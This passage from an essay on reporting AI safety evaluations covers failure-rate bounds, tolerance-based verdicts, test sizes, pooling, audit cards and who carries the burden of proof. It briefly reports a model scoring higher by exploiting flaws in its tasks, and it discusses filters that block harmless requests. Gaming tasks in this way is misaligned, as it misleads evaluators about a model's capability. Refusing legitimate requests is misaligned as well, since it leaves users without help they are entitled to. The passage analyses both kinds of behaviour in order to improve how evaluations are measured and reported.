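Declaring the tolerance before testing also shows whether the test is large enough to establish that a category is acceptable. With a tolerance of 1%, a test of 60 prompts is too small to do so, even if every answer is harmless. Three or more failures would show that the rate is too high, and fewer would be inconclusive. The evaluator can then enlarge the test or describe it as a check for failure rates far above the tolerance.

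### Publishing counts, denominators and bounds

Readers can use the failure count and the number of prompts to calculate a bound themselves or combine several tests. Developers seldom publish both. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

A bound is useful beyond the test only if the prompts represent a larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from an unseen population of similar questions, and gives formulas for calculating the uncertainty in a score, comparing two models and planning the size of a test. Evaluators should therefore describe that population as precisely as they can. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not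 direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Calling this category "finding planted errors" is less likely to mislead readers than calling it "laboratory troubleshooting".

The denominator should include only usable prompts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends checking for broken tasks, such as those with missing files or wrong answer keys. If 20 of the 60 prompts in the example were unusable, the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to 7.2%.

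Even official advice on uncertainty can turn an inconclusive comparison into a finding of no difference. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87 and the intervals overlap, the guidance suggests, there may be statistically "no reason to believe one is better than the other". That goes too far, because if the two results are independent, the interval for the four-point difference runs from about 6 points worse to 14 points better. The second model is probably better, and could be much better.

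Publishing results by category could also help attackers by showing them where a model is weakest. A high failure rate for one kind of attack might be worth withholding until the developer has fixed the weakness. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The public version can keep the row for that category, state that the developer is withholding the result, and name an outsider who has seen it.

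Outsiders can also disclose whether the developer censored them. Jurkovic and colleagues did so with a "redaction summary statement" in their review of Anthropic's risk report. That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators will see information the company cannot publish, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

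### Four verdicts

A category is *below tolerance* if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the tolerance, and *above tolerance* if the lower bound is above it. The lower bound is the lowest rate compatible with the data, again at 95% one-sided confidence. If the tolerance lies between the two bounds, the result is *inconclusive*. A category without data is *not tested* but still gets a row.

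In this example, the developer has set a tolerance of 1% for each of four categories.

| Category | Failures | Prompts | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.21% | Below tolerance |
| B | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | Inconclusive |
| C | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% | Above tolerance |
| D | none recorded | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown | Not tested |
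| *Pooled* | *32* | *4,060* | *0.79%* | *0.57%* | *1.06%* | |

A developer that published only the pooled rate of 0.79% would appear to have met the tolerance. That rate would not show that one category fails three times as often as the developer allows, that another could be worse still, and that a third was never tested. Category A supplies three-quarters of the prompts, so it largely determines the pooled rate. Publishing the pooled upper bound helps a little, since 1.06% is just over the tolerance. But another 1,000 harmless answers in category A would lower that bound to 0.85% without any change in the results for B, C or D.

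Category B has the lowest observed rate and the highest upper bound. A reader who ranked the categories by observed rate would think it the safest of the four.

The verdict for category A is fairly robust. If the grader had missed half of the harmful answers, the upper bound would double to 0.42%, still well under 1%. But the verdict applies only to requests like those in the test, so "below tolerance" is a better label than "safe".

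The method would have changed several of the earlier reports. The main result of the laboratory trial would be inconclusive if the most an evaluator would accept was an increase of 50%. In London, if the national guideline were the limit, false alerts for Black people would probably count as below tolerance, but the comparison between groups would be inconclusive. The hypothetical New York group of 1,900 applicants would be reported as showing a disparity instead of being left out.

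Sorting results into verdicts could recreate the problem of the 5% significance cutoff. If the tolerance is 1%, a category with an upper bound of 0.98% would pass and one with 1.02% would not, although the evidence is nearly the same, so readers need the bounds next to the verdict. The tolerance is still a better cutoff than a P value of 5%, because it is an amount of harm and someone has to justify the choice.

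In tests of what a model can do, a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. A developer should therefore also avoid giving a "below tolerance" verdict while more effort keeps producing better results. In one set of cyberattack tests by UK AISI, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

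Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks. Evaluators need to check for scores that are too low and scores that are too high before they judge a model's capability.

### False alarms and borrowed data

The more categories an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. Verdicts based on a tolerance produce far fewer false alarms than significance tests if most categories have failure rates well below the tolerance. Suppose each of 44 categories has 300 prompts, a true failure rate of 0.5% and a tolerance of 1%. A category needs seven failures to be judged above tolerance, which happens by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 44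 categories is about 4%, compared with about 90% for 44 significance tests.

Categories can also pass by mistake. If all 44 had true rates exactly at the tolerance, about two would pass by chance, so a developer that singles out the categories it passed should correct for the number it tested. A claim that every category is below tolerance needs no such correction, because it requires every category to pass, and any unacceptable category has at most a 5% chance of passing.

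Partial pooling could hide a problem in category B. Adding 100 imaginary prompts at the pooled failure rate would cut B's upper bound from 4.9% to about 1.6%, whether or not B resembles the other categories. The evaluator can publish the pooled estimate in a separate column and state the assumption that B resembles the other categories, but should base the verdict on B's own data.

### What would settle an inconclusive result

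Stating how many more prompts a category needs gives a developer something to act on, which "more research is needed" does not. Category B would pass with 239 more prompts, or 299 in total, if none of them produced a failure. It would need 473 in total with one failure and 628 with two.

The model is more likely to pass the further its true rate of harmful answers is below the 1% tolerance. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 79% chance that the next 239 answers will all be harmless. If it is 0.5%, the chance is only 30%, and a new test would need about 2,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

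The evaluator should fix the size of the new test in advance. An evaluator who checks after 299 prompts, then extends the test to 473 after one failure and to 628 after two, gives the category three chances to pass. A category with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The sequential tests described earlier let evaluators check as they go without this problem.

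Some results will stay inconclusive because the harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect reliably. For such categories, Kaur wants developers to state that clean test results cannot establish safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

Uplift trials often have too few participants. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial of chatbots argues in a post for METR (2026) that the trial was very informative despite its inconclusive main result, partly because it settled a dispute about how well novices do without AI. That baseline makes it easier to plan the size of the next trial and to interpret a larger effect if one appears. But GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that many critical threats will need trials that are substantially harder to design, and recommends piloting trials with experts now. More data on novices would not settle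 how much risk expert attackers pose, so a report on that risk should not list it as the missing evidence.

### What existing proposals add

Kaur's "claims ladder" matches the size of a test to the strongest claim a clean result supports. The table gives the number of prompts each claim requires, depending on how often a dangerous model would do harm. As before, the claims about odds compare the dangerous model with one that does harm half as often.

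| Claim after a clean result | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated upper bound | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of danger have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of danger have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of danger have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

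With 60 clean prompts, category B is on the lowest rung at every rate shown, so the developer can publish no claim stronger than the upper bound of 4.9%. If a dangerous model does harm 1% of the time, the clean result lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 50% to about 42%.

The ladder measures how far a result should change someone's mind, which a verdict does not. But it covers only results with no failures, so it leaves out category A, whose two failures in 3,000 prompts are better evidence of safety than no failures in 60. It also requires an assumption about how often a dangerous model does harm, whereas the four verdicts require only a tolerance.

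Kaur also provides a template with 22 fields for each harm category. The fields cover the counts and bounds, how similar the prompts are to one another, how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and how the evaluated model handles new kinds of attack. Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting existing measurements rather than making new ones. That is true of the counts, but a developer that has never run its attack on a known dangerous model would have to do so.

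A developer that completed the template for 44 categories would publish 968 entries, and few people would read them. Long lists of unknowns can make readers less attentive, as may have happened with the sentence about older patients on drug labels. Some of the ten AI evaluation experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) said that policymakers lack time and tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level.

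A developer could therefore open with the number of categories under each verdict, then list the most dangerous ones that did not pass, and leave the full table for specialists. Stating the upper bound and the data needed under each inconclusive result would show whether the category nearly passed or fell far short, which readers couldn't learn from an identical warning on every row. The opening summary should never drop a severe category to save space. Developers would need to test the list with readers to find out how long it can get before they stop reading it.

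Staufer and colleagues propose a reporting format called an audit card. It records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly each covered such points, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 0.86 overall, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Three reports gave details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

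This information helps readers judge why a test was small. Sixty prompts from a volunteer with a week of access call for a different response than 60 from a developer that could have run 60,000. The card also includes what would make the findings obsolete, which none of the 20 reports stated. A "below tolerance" verdict should be reported with the model version it applies to and the changes that would invalidate the verdict, such as further training or new tools.

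Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how a model's response affects the likelihood and severity of harm. The four verdicts do not reflect severity unless the evaluator builds it into the categories, so mild and severe failures need separate rows and tolerances.

Anthropic also explains that "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. If an earlier version had failed 6% of the time in category C and the new one failed 3% of the time, the new one could truthfully be called safer, but its failure rate would still be three times the tolerance. Comparisons between versions are useful to developers, but users also need to know whether the current version is acceptable.

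Another proposal for uplift trials is to adopt clinical research standards, such as the CONSORT checklist for reporting results and its companion, SPIRIT, for the trial's plan. Medical statisticians also define beforehand which effect they want to estimate, including how to treat people who drop out. Whether the cell-culture result in the laboratory trial was significant depended on that choice. AI researchers who adopted CONSORT would still have to add a tolerance. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests comes closer to including one, since developers following it are meant to state which results would rule a capability in or out.

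### Who should carry the burden of proof

A developer that preferred not to find problems could stop at 60 prompts in every category and report every category as "inconclusive". This would benefit the developer only if it could then release the model as usual, so safeguards should stay in place for any category marked "inconclusive" or "not tested" until that category passes.

The best reason for placing the burden on developers is that they control how much data exists. They can run another thousand prompts far more easily than the people exposed to the model can. They also know the most about how the model works, and they profit from releasing it. The police are in a similar position, except that a passer-by cannot choose a different police force.

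But a burden of proof that no evidence could meet would amount to a ban. For very rare harms, a developer must be able to meet it in other ways, such as testing the model with expert attacks that have worked on a model known to be dangerous, or using safeguards that limit the damage. The developer would still have to present this evidence and let outsiders examine it.

Wider safety margins also burden users. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with filters that block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. The company also judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and kept the previous version's biological safeguards. Blocking some harmless requests is reasonable when the potential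 harm is severe, but when it is mild and reversible, blocking thousands of legitimate users to prevent a few bad answers may do more harm than it prevents, and the developer should set a looser tolerance.

Small groups pose a harder problem. If category B were a language with few speakers, a developer might find it cheaper to drop the language than to collect 239 more good prompts in it. The speakers would lose the product, and some would turn to a model that nobody had tested in their language. A two-stage tolerance, like the limits for diabetes drugs, would reduce this risk. The 60 clean prompts already meet a tolerance of 5%, so the developer could release the model in that language and then have six months to show that the failure rate is below 1%. This approach suits moderate harms, but it would be reckless for help with weapons, where a single failure in those six months could be catastrophic.

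An inconclusive result can justify keeping a safeguard, but critics need other evidence to tell the public that the model is dangerous.

A developer that has the burden of proof can make it as light as it likes if it also chooses its own tolerance. FDA set the limits that diabetes drug companies had to meet, and a regulator could do the same for the most severe harms from AI. Until one does, developers can at least publish their tolerances before testing and ask evaluators with no financial stake in the company to judge whether those tolerances are too loose.
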